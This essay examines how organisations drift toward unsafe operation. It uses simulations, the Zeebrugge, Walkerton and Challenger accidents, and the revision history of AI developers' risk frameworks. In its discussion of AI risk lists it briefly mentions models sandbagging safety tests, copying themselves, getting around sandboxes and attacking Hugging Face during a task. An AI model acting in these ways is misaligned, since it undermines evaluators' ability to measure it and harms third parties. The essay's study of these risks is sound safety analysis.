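G is the gap between ideal and actual safety, S* is the best possible level of safety, O is the operator's safety level, and I is the safety level of industry standards. If S* is 1 and both O and I are 0.8, the gap is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 0.36. Because O and I are multiplied, the gap is larger than the shortfall in either one. If the operator improves to 1 while the standards stay at 0.8, a gap of 0.2 remains.

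The operator in the model is unlikely to keep its safety level at 1, because that level gradually follows the industry standard. As the standard ages, the operator's safety level therefore falls too. Rasmussen mostly described practice moving while the standard stayed in place, whereas Dekker's account of Alaska Airlines describes a standard that moved. The confidence trap model includes both kinds of movement and lets one affect the other.

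### From quiet years to disaster

The main simulation covers ten years. For the first five, failures become rarer, trust grows and the emergency reserves shrink, while the gap between ideal and actual safety slowly widens. Around month 52, the gap becomes too large for someone inside the company to ignore, and they go public. The warning has some effect, but not enough to prevent a disaster, which follows when the chance of a disastrous event exceeds what the reserves can absorb, around month 63.

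The disaster prompts the industry to re-examine its standards, and safety improves sharply. But the drive to re-examine them fades after about 30 months, and erosion starts to dominate again. Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary similarly jumps inward after a painful accident and then creeps back out.

The modellers raised and lowered each constant by 10% to test how much the result depended on their choice of numbers. At most a dozen constants made a significant difference. A disaster occurred within ten years in all 24 runs with a higher or lower value for one of the twelve most influential constants. The changes affected only when it happened and how large it was.

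The modellers chose the original values to reproduce the pattern of disasters such as the Alaska Airlines crash, so small changes to those values tend to produce similar results. The exercise shows that the simulated disaster doesn't depend on one finely tuned number. It can't show that disasters are nearly inevitable, or how often real industries follow this path, because the modellers didn't fit the model to a sample that included industries where no disaster occurred.

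Larger changes did prevent a disaster during the ten years, as these results from *Supplement S1* show.

| Change to the model | Result over ten years |
|---|---|
| Set the initial safety level to the maximum instead of 0.7 | Drift slows, with no fundamental change |
| Reduce normal cooperation between regulator and operator from 0.5 to 0.3 or less | No disaster |
| Have insiders go public when the gap reaches 0.56 instead of 0.72 | No disaster, with six rounds of whistleblowing |
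| Double the effect of lessons from common failures on industry standards | No disaster, but only just |

The result for the initial safety level is the most relevant to risk lists. In the model, even an industry that begins with perfect standards drifts toward disaster, because its standards erode while revisions slow down. If AI is similar, a developer can't solve the problem by writing an unusually good list at the start.

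The result for lessons from common failures is weaker than it looks. When the modellers raised this effect by 75% instead of doubling it, a disaster still occurred. Doubling it prevented a disaster during the ten simulated years, but the reserves ended at 0.45 and the likelihood of a disaster at 0.43, so the disaster had probably only been delayed beyond that period. A milder combination of the three changes that worked also produced good results, with only one round of whistleblowing, at the very end.

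The remedies that worked don't include an annual review because the model doesn't have one. Its update delay depends entirely on failures. This is a serious difference from AI developers such as OpenAI, which commits to reviewing its framework on a set schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong. Fixed reviews might prevent standards from freezing in the way the model describes, depending on what happens at them. If reviewers meet every year but change little because there have been no serious incidents, their list can still freeze.

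The model's treatment of commercial pressure also seems unrealistic. Operators trade safety for productivity only while productivity is below its target. In the main simulation, it is below target only because of failures, so the pressure to cut corners weakens as failures become rarer. But a company whose equipment works well still has competitors, and Rasmussen thought that the pressure to save money never stopped. With constant pressure, the simulated operator would presumably drift faster.

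*Can We Stop Giants Failing Us*, an INSEAD Knowledge article about the research, applies the model to the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing designed and certified the flight-control system at the centre of the crashes, and modified it in small steps without oversight from the regulator. This fits the idea that a technology can change while the safety arrangements meant to cover it stay the same. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

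### How often should people review a list?

The confidence trap model represents an industry's standards as a single number between 0 and 1, so a list with a missing hazard can get the same score as a list that covers every hazard slightly badly. A simple calculation can at least count the missing hazards, and the example below does this with invented numbers.

New hazards arise at a rate of r a year. Reviews take place every T years, and it takes a further L years to add a hazard to the list once reviewers have recognised it. A hazard that appears at a random time waits T/2 years for the next review, on average, and then L years more. To get the average number of unlisted hazards, we multiply the rate at which they arise by how long each one stays unlisted:

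r(T/2 + L)

The same reasoning applies to a shop. If two customers arrive every minute and each stays for ten minutes, the shop will have about twenty customers in it at any time.

If two hazards arise each year and listing takes three months, then r is 2 and L is 0.25. Annual reviews leave an average of 1.5 hazards unlisted, and six-monthly reviews leave 1.0. Even daily reviews would leave about 0.5, because each hazard would still take three months to list.

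This assumes that reviewers recognise every hazard at the first opportunity. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching a given hazard, catching it takes two reviews on average, which adds a full review interval to the average wait. Annual reviews then leave an average of 3.5 hazards unlisted.

| Time between reviews | Unlisted hazards if reviewers recognise all of them | Unlisted hazards if each review catches half |
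|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Six months | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Three months | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The share of gaps that reviewers recognise can therefore matter more than how often they meet. Reviewers who catch every gap once a year leave fewer gaps than reviewers who catch half of them every six months. The second group would have to meet every four months to match the first.

The numbers may also overstate how well reviews work, because they treat each review as a fresh chance to notice a hazard. People who miss a hazard in January may miss it again in July for the same reason. The committees that extended the maintenance intervals at Alaska Airlines met repeatedly without good data on how fast the part was wearing out. If reviewers never receive the information that would reveal half of the hazards, the list will be missing one more hazard every year, however often they meet.

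Triggered reviews can help with the hazards that have an obvious starting date. If half of the new hazards arrive with a new model, and each model release triggers a review that catches them immediately, those hazards wait only three months to get onto the list. The rest still wait nine months on average under annual review. The average number unlisted falls to 1.0, the same improvement as moving every review to a six-month cycle. (The true figure might be slightly lower, since the extra reviews could also catch some of the other hazards.)

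In the same calculation, if AI changes faster and the rate of new hazards doubles from two to four a year, moving from annual to six-monthly reviews doesn't fully compensate. The number of unlisted hazards still rises from 1.5 to 2.0, because adding a hazard to the list takes as long as before, and twice as many new hazards appear in that time.

A simple count treats all hazards as equally important, but one serious omission could matter more than ten minor ones. An even bigger problem is that we lack most of the inputs. OpenAI publishes its review interval, but we can't work out from it how many new hazards arise each year or how often reviewers recognise them. The simulations in this section don't fill the gap, because none of them uses a value measured for AI. They can support the claim that ordinary pressures are enough to cause drift and that standards can freeze while a technology changes,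 but we can't use them to estimate whether AI risk lists go out of date in months or in decades.

*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) argues that drift in software will be difficult to measure. Many useful measurements are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its time, so when one share rises another has to fall. Common methods of detecting anomalies can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk. For example, a team might move 10% of its time from testing to new features, or from new features to testing. A detector that looks only at the size of the change would treat both shifts as equally worrying.

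Krasnovsky points out that software also changes its structure so often that a fixed set of categories can go out of date before the rare accident it was meant to warn about happens. A developer that tracked how often users accept a suggested line of code would learn little from that figure once most of them had switched to agents that run commands. It would have to review its measurements as well as its list of risks.

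## What accident investigations in other industries show

The simulations show that drift follows from plausible assumptions about pressure and feedback. Safety researchers mostly rely on accident investigations to find out whether real organisations drift in this way. These investigations reveal years of memos, maintenance records and testimony that a company would not normally publish.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

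On 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed by September 1987.

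The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain, who could not see them from the bridge, assumed they were closed. Rasmussen asked why the ship's safety had come to depend so heavily on one crewman. He drew a tree of the decisions behind the accident, which people in different departments and companies had made at different times.

One branch of the tree concerns stability. The shipyard added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, and the ferry company sometimes let too many passengers on board. Each reduced the margin in the designers' stability analysis. But a truck company that overloads a vehicle has little reason to think about whether a ferry will capsize.

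The other main branch concerns docking. The company had built the ship for the route to Calais, where the ramps could load both vehicle decks at once. Zeebrugge had a single ramp that could not reach the upper deck at high tide, so the crew pumped water into tanks at the front to lower the bow. Pumping it out took time, and on the day of the accident the ferry sailed with its bow still low, which brought the open doors closer to the sea.

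Crewing and scheduling made things worse. The crossing from Zeebrugge took longer than the one from Calais, so the company thought it could manage with fewer officers. The officer responsible for checking the doors was also supposed to be on the bridge before departure, and managers were pressing crews to leave promptly. As a rule of thumb, captains treated the ship as ready for sea unless someone told them otherwise.

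Rasmussen saw these as local attempts to save money. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, judged the company more harshly, writing that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected it from top to bottom. Its ferries had sailed with open doors before, and managers had refused captains' requests for an inexpensive warning light on the bridge. At least that refusal was hard to defend even on what managers knew at the time, so drift does not fully explain the accident.

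### Would a yearly review have caught it?

If the company had kept a hazard list and reviewed it every January, the list would probably have included flooding through the bow doors, because the danger was obvious and ferries had already put to sea with their doors open. Reviewers might well have rated the risk as low, assuming that one crew member closed the doors and an officer checked, as the standing orders seemed to provide. A reviewer would have had to watch a few departures or talk to the captains to discover that the check had lapsed.

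A review triggered by the ship's move to the Zeebrugge route might have done better. The move changed the ramp, the use of ballast and the number of officers, but not the ship itself. The company knew when the move would happen, so it could have reassessed the ship's risks then. An AI developer is in a similar position when customers put an existing model into new scaffolding, except that the developer may not know about the change.

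Listing a hazard doesn't guarantee that anyone will control it. By 1994, seven years after Zeebrugge, people in the industry knew that water on a vehicle deck could capsize a ferry. That year, the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic Sea after its bow visor broke off in a storm, and 852 people died.

Rasmussen and Svedung used the Estonia investigation and a study of oil tankers to map the conflicts among the organisations responsible for safety at sea. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition weakened the influence of insurers and national authorities. Shipowners also influenced the classification societies, the private bodies that set and check technical standards for ships, and together they did not keep legislators properly informed. Reviewing a standard more often may not help much if the people who maintain it are under the same commercial pressure as the people who follow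 it.

### Walkerton as a test of the theory

Zeebrugge is a weak test of Rasmussen's theory because he used the accident to develop it. A better test would be an accident that happened after he published his predictions.

In May 2000, E. coli contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and about 2,300 became ill. The researchers Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen used the public inquiry's 700-page report to test Rasmussen's framework.

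Vicente and Christoffersen drew several predictions from the framework. The accident should have had many causes, at every level from the physical equipment up to the government. People at different levels should have been poorly coordinated, partly because they got little feedback about how their decisions affected each other. Working practices should have migrated over time, at more than one level, under pressure to save money and effort. This migration should have gradually worn down the defences until an ordinary event set off the accident. They compared these predictions with the causes the inquiry had identified and found close agreement.

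Heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied the town of Walkerton. For years, the operators had used too little chlorine and written false readings in their logs, partly because they believed the water was safe without chlorine. The provincial government had cut the budget of the ministry that inspected waterworks. In 1996 the province also stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories, and it did not require the private laboratories that took over to report bad results to health officials. When a private laboratory found bacteria in Walkerton's water, it told the town's utility, whose manager concealed the result.

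But some of the predictions were almost certain to be confirmed, because an inquiry that can examine everything from the well to the provincial cabinet will usually find something wrong at every level. Ali (2004), in *A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton*, points out that official public health investigations tend to treat the political context as outside their scope, while popular accounts focus on individuals and play down ecological factors. A narrower investigation of the same outbreak would have given Rasmussen's framework less support.

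The prediction about migration is harder to meet, because it requires practices to have worsened over time. Walkerton provides mixed evidence for it. The operators' bad habits were old, and it is not obvious that they steadily worsened. The government made the clearest changes, and one of them, the closure of the public testing service, happened abruptly on a known date.

Another explanation puts less weight on pressure. In a workshop volume from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, Steve Hrudey and Elizabeth Hrudey describe the outbreak as entirely preventable and name human error and duplicity as prominent causes. They also blame complacency, which comes easily in North America because outbreaks from drinking water are rare there. This explanation is compatible with Rasmussen's theory, but someone who accepted it would probably start by training and checking the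 operators, whereas Rasmussen would start with the pressures on them.

The Walkerton outbreak shows that updating a safety standard does not ensure that it is applied to existing operations. In 1994, Ontario updated its drinking-water guidelines to call for continuous monitoring at wells that surface water could contaminate. The well in Walkerton was one of these, and the inquiry concluded that continuous monitors would have prevented the outbreak. But the ministry had no programme for finding out which existing wells the new guideline covered, and the Walkerton well was still operating under an approval from the 1970s. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding a hazard to its list and then assessing only new models for it.

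Researchers later applied Rasmussen's approach to foodborne E. coli outbreaks in Britain and again found that workers, managers and regulators had failed to pass on what they knew. This extends the theory to a second industry, but the researchers also started with outbreaks and worked backwards to their causes.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a different account of how standards slip. She studied NASA after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) places her among the social scientists who moved into safety research from the 1980s onward and gave it a new interest in organisations.

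Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and the engineers who designed them had not expected the gas to damage the rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, they found that it had. They investigated, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still hold, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and when the damage was somewhat worse, they analysed it again and widened the range they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

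The valve crew at the chemical plant know that they are skipping tests. By contrast, the engineers in Vaughan's account mostly followed NASA's rules, including those for documenting and accepting risks, but changed their view of what the evidence meant. Pressure to launch mattered mainly because it shaped what everyone at NASA regarded as a reasonable argument, so nobody had to think of themselves as trading safety for the schedule.

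The two processes call for different remedies. If a crew is skipping tests to save time, a manager can give them more time and check that they do the tests. This would not have helped the shuttle engineers, who were already spending a lot of time on the problem. They needed someone to ask whether they would have accepted this damage in 1980, before they got used to it. One way to do this is to write down in advance which results would count as a failure, and to require a separate justification for any later change to that criterion.

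Both processes can act on the same decision. In 1997, at the last check of an aircraft that later crashed, Alaska Airlines found that wear in the tail mechanism was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. According to Dekker, the rules did not make clear whether the part had to be replaced, and the maintenance base had no replacement in stock. Over the next six days staff measured again, found less wear, and released the plane. Cost gave them a reason to prefer the second measurement, and because such measurements often varied widely where they worked, the better result did not look suspicious.

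An AI developer could normalise deviance while keeping to its own risk list. For example, its evaluators might see unexpected behaviour when testing a model, find an explanation that makes it seem harmless, and then treat the same behaviour in the next model as nothing new. The developer would be applying the same list more leniently.

### The selection problem

All of these cases have the same weakness as evidence. The researchers started with an accident and looked for drift behind it, but did not study organisations that had cut similar corners under similar pressure without having an accident.

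In an invented example, 1,000 organisations are under commercial pressure and ten of them have a serious accident. Investigators examine those ten and find that all had drifted. This finding is compatible with two very different situations.

| | Drift is rare | Drift is common |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that drifted | 20 | 900 |
| Accidents among them | 10 | 10 |
| Accidents among the rest | 0 | 0 |
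| Chance that a drifting organisation had an accident | 50% | 1.1% |

Accident investigators' files would look the same whether drift toward the boundary of safe operation is an emergency or is how nearly everyone works and rarely leads to disaster.

If 900 of 1,000 organisations had drifted and all ten accidents happened among those 900, we couldn't be confident that drift causes accidents. Even if accidents happened at random, there would be about a one in three chance that all ten would fall among the 900.

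Hindsight makes the problem worse. Rasmussen complained that investigators can always find a broken rule, but the same complaint applies to his own theory. Every company makes decisions that save money, so an investigator who looks for them in the lead-up to an accident will find some.

Researchers would struggle to say which changes in practice count as drift even without an accident to bias them. Kenneth Pettersen and Paul Schulman discuss this problem in a *Safety Science* paper on drift, adaptation, resilience and reliability. A crew that departs from the written procedure may be eroding a safeguard or may have found a better way to do the job, and people often can't tell which at the time. If researchers call the change drift when an accident follows and adaptation when none does, then drift leads to accidents by definition.

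*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper on the "New View" of safety, the school with which Dekker is associated, goes further. It states that no published, peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of the school's propositions are valid. The paper criticizes the school as a whole, including its claims about how to manage safety, and doesn't address drift in particular. But drift's defenders lack the kind of study that would answer this criticism.

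### How defenders of drift reply

Dekker shares the worry about hindsight. He complains that ordinary accident reports list failures and deficiencies that look obvious afterwards, without explaining why nobody saw them before. At Alaska Airlines, mechanics greased the tail mechanism at night, sometimes in the rain, reaching through two panels with barely enough room for one hand. The accident report counted such difficulties among the causes, but the mechanics had never reported them as incidents because the job was always like that. Dekker asks how the work made sense to the people doing it, and so tries to avoid judging them by the outcome.

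Some of the evidence is also hard to attribute to hindsight. The airline's dated records, made long before the crash, show a maintenance interval that got longer with each change. An investigator may choose to trace this interval and ignore others that stayed the same or got shorter, but can't invent the trend in the records.

Defenders can add that the organisations that drifted without an accident may only have been lucky so far, as Alaska Airlines was for years.

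An organisation can drift toward the boundary of safe operation without having had an accident yet, so a clean record doesn't prove that it is safe. This also makes the theory hard to disprove. If its defenders count every accident as support and say that organisations without one just haven't had it yet, no observation could count against the theory. They therefore need to say in advance how much more often drifting organisations should have accidents than others, and over what period.

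### What a fair test would need

Some researchers have already studied cases that ended well. Storseth, Tinmannsvik and Oien (2009) examined high-risk incidents from which organisations recovered, and looked for factors that contributed to the recovery. A group at Berkeley, which Haavik mentions alongside Vaughan, studied "high reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. These studies help correct for the focus on accidents, but they also select on the outcome, and researchers who look only at successes can't tell whether organisations that failed had the same good habits.

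A fair test would choose the organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents. The MD-80, the type of aircraft that Alaska Airlines flew, would have been a good subject because many airlines operated it, with the same tail mechanism and the same need to save money. Researchers could have decided beforehand what size of change in maintenance intervals counted as drift, recorded how each airline's intervals changed, and then compared the wear on the parts. Measuring wear would have spared them from waiting for crashes, which are too rare to compare. People assessing records that call for judgement, such as the minutes of safety meetings, shouldn't know which airline had the accident.

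Studies like this are rare, partly because it is much harder for investigators to know what to look for where nothing has gone wrong. They are also expensive, and a company that hasn't had an accident has little reason to open its files. A study of AI agents might be cheaper, because thousands of companies use the same few models and the software can record which permissions each company grants and how long people spend reading a command before they approve it. A developer could follow a random sample of customers for a year and compare how often agents did damage at companies that had loosened their supervision and at those that hadn't. Without such a comparison, the AI incidents of 2026 have the same selection problem as the ferry and shuttle accidents.

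The case studies give reasonable support to the first two steps of the argument about AI risk lists, at least as a description of what can happen. Organisations under pressure have moved toward accidents through decisions that mostly seemed sensible to the people making them. The ferry's move to Zeebrugge gives some support to the third step, since the new setting created dangers even though the ship had not changed. But we can't judge from these cases how common any of this is.

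The investigations don't give a reliable speed of drift either. At Alaska Airlines, the interval between greasings roughly doubled from the manufacturer's original recommendation in the twenty years to 1985, then more than tripled in the next eleven. At NASA, about four years passed between the first damaged ring and the loss of Challenger. These speeds come from organisations that had disasters and whose equipment changed slowly, so we have no good reason to expect a software company to drift at the same rate. The fourth step, that hazards change faster than people review their lists, therefore needs evidence from the lists themselves.

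## How AI risk lists have been revised

AI companies usually date their risk lists and publish a summary of changes with each new version. Anyone who compares the versions can see when a company added a hazard, removed it, or changed what it promised to do about it. If hazards change faster than people review the lists, companies have probably added some hazards late.

### What the lists cover

OpenAI has two risk lists. The older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities that the company considers most dangerous, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach. The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of it to show how the company meets legal requirements. Anthropic has a *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

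Governments have written lists too. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and defines the catastrophic risks the framework must address. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which face stricter rules. An EU Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act.

| List and date | Hazards | Scheduled review | Triggers for earlier review | Duty to look for unlisted risks |
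|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI self-improvement | At least yearly | Significant new information, or a risk of severe harm that develops quickly | General risk assessment, plus periodic review of five "research" areas |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Risk report every three to six months, but no set date for the policy itself | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Each report must explain how Anthropic chose which risks to assess |
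| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | At least yearly | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate | Risk identification is part of each assessment |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Framework at least yearly, and reports on the most capable models every six months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework or a report is no longer adequate | Yes, a structured search for other systemic risks |
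| EU AI Act, high-risk list, 2024 | Eight areas of use, including employment, education and law enforcement | Yearly, by the European Commission | None set | A broader review every four years considers new areas |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving weapons, unsupervised crime or cyber attack, or loss of control | At least yearly | Developers choose their own and must publish them | None beyond the definition |

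Company lists mostly cover capabilities, while the AI Act lists uses, which makes the Act's list unusually hard to extend. The European Commission can add a new use within one of the Act's eight areas, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. A chatbot that harmed lonely users by acting as their companion would probably fall outside all eight.

The two newer legal texts name loss of control, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two developers could therefore both comply while looking for different things.

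Most of the triggers respond to a new or more capable model. OpenAI goes further and also reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as a major new feature, if the change makes its earlier safety reports no longer applicable. It's less clear whether this covers a feature that a customer adds, as GitHub did when it put OpenAI's GPT-4o into agent mode. (GPT-4o was probably too weak to reach OpenAI's thresholds in any case.)

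Anthropic has no trigger for changes in how customers use a model, but each of its risk reports must describe where the company's safeguards have departed from those in the previous report and how this affects the level of risk. Such a report could reveal that staff had gradually stopped using a safeguard, if somebody told the people writing it.

OpenAI also limits which hazards can join its older list. It tracks a capability only if the capability can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must also have been unable to cause the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021, and the harm must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy.

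These tests keep the list short, and some hazards that fail them go onto a secondary list for research. That second list includes "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. But the last test is poorly suited to harms that build up slowly. If millions of people gradually came to depend on a chatbot in ways they could still reverse, the harm might never qualify, however large it became.

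### Frequent revision and new hazards

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first revision took almost 13 months, but the latest five versions came out within 134 days. Judged by how often it is revised, the policy looks very up to date.

Few of the revisions added a hazard. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that could help state weapons programmes. Most of the 2026 updates after the February rewrite changed existing thresholds or rules about reporting. So we can't use the number of versions to judge how well a list covers new hazards.

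Some revisions corrected a list that had been too strict. In the first version, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. It later decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not justify them, and made it a reason for further testing instead.

The automated research threshold shows that a hazard can be hard to define even after people have recognised it. In the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

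Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine each year, doubling it means multiplying the scale by 81 (9 × 9) in a year, which is much harder than multiplying it by 18.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that a dramatic speedup from AI tools would not count if progress was slowing for other reasons and the overall rate stayed the same, because the trend might continue. This is a reasonable way to define runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could take over a large share of the research without crossing the second part of the threshold.

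Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision like this makes the threshold more accurate or only more convenient. Anthropic gave its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." But a company flirting with the margin, in Cook and Rasmussen's phrase, could also give plausible reasons for each change.

Anthropic has also found drawbacks to frequent checks. Its first policy called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In 2024 it changed the trigger to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and left them less time to improve their methods. The earlier calculation about review intervals assumed that reviewers catch the same share of hazards however often they meet. If hurried reviewers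 catch a smaller share, more frequent reviews could leave more hazards unlisted.

### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which included persuasion as a risk category. The highest threshold covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse.

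The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI also had a responsibility. His objection is limited but seems right, because a developer can support laws on labelling AI-generated content and still test how persuasive its next model is. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons.

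Other companies handled the same hazard differently. Google DeepMind left manipulation out of its first framework in May 2024 and added it in September 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for manipulation and mentions it mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its overseers.

In May 2026, OpenAI put manipulation back on its risk lists through the Frontier Governance Framework, about 13 months after it dropped persuasion from the older framework. The EU Code of Practice names harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, so OpenAI had a legal reason to include it.

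OpenAI had recognised the hazard in 2023, so those 13 months were not a recognition lag. Google DeepMind's 21-month delay after OpenAI's first list is also hard to call a recognition lag, since its staff could read what OpenAI had published. The companies disagreed about whether persuasion was severe enough to belong on a list of catastrophic risks, and more frequent reviews would not necessarily have settled that.

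### Emotional reliance and sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so noticeably sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then acknowledged that its release process had not included a specific test for sycophancy. It published the results of such tests when it launched GPT-5 that August.

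Three and a half months is quick, but researchers had known about sycophancy for much longer. A team at Anthropic published measurements of it in language models in December 2022, about two years and eight months before OpenAI reported it as part of a major release. An embarrassing failure seems to have moved it into routine testing.

Emotional reliance took longer to be added to risk lists. In its safety documentation for GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI discussed the possibility that users would become attached to the model. That October, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in February. She alleged that his attachment to one of the chatbots had contributed to his death. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

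The lag was about 12 months if the lawsuit counts as the first widely known report of serious harm. It was 14 months measured from OpenAI's own warning and 20 months measured from the boy's death. Each of these lags is shorter than two annual review cycles, and a thorough review in early 2025 could have caught the hazard.

OpenAI reviewed its main list in April 2025, ten days before it released the sycophantic update. It explained why persuasion no longer belonged on the list and said it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. So the people revising the list knew about this kind of harm, but they left it to other teams because the list was for catastrophes.

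The case supports the claim that known hazards can take a year or more to reach routine testing, but it does not show that scaffolding caused the delay. A chatbot without scaffolding can flatter people or encourage them to depend on it, and the hazard probably grew because many more people began using chatbots for advice and company. This explanation fits the part of the third step about wider use.

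### Cyber attack, listed early

OpenAI included cyber attacks in its list in December 2023, when its models were far from being able to carry out a serious attack alone. By the 2025 version, the highest risk level, called Critical, covered a "tool-augmented model" that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. Including tools in the definition made it less likely that better scaffolding would make the list out of date.

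On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

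The hazard had therefore been on the list for about 32 months before OpenAI found that a model had reached the top level. This case counts against the view that lists always trail events. People saw the danger early because computer security was already a large field with well-understood attacks and each generation of models was visibly better at programming.

However, OpenAI had not finished writing the response. The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, and much of it dated from 2023. OpenAI already had Astra when it worked out the safeguards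 for the model.

A different OpenAI model had also caused trouble without reaching the top level. It had attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's list already mentioned that a capable model could get around a sandbox. A correct description of the hazard was apparently not enough to keep the precautions up to date.

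These cases don't establish a typical lag between a public failure and a hazard's listing. The lag was a few months for sycophancy and about a year or more for emotional reliance, while cyber attack was listed more than two and a half years before the public failure. The three hazards were also chosen because they are well known, so they can't represent all the others.

The revision record also makes lists look better than they are, because it contains only hazards that somebody eventually recognised. If a hazard became serious in 2025 and nobody has noticed it yet, its lag is already long, but it doesn't appear in the record. The average lag for listed hazards would therefore be too short.

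### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can keep the same list of hazards but change what it will do about them. The most important example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the 2025 version, the company had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in practice this meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the next level of danger.

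The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make strong arguments that their models are safe, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of the recommendations alone. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, though this commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

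Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

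Holden Karnofsky, giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. So the old pledge was weaker than many readers thought, although a company still has to explain itself when it revises a pledge.

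The rewrite partly fits Rasmussen's account, because Anthropic gives competition as its reason and the change removes a commitment that could have been very expensive. Each developer can also cite competition from the others, so a series of reasonable decisions could leave the industry with less protection than any company wanted. Anthropic recognises this and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

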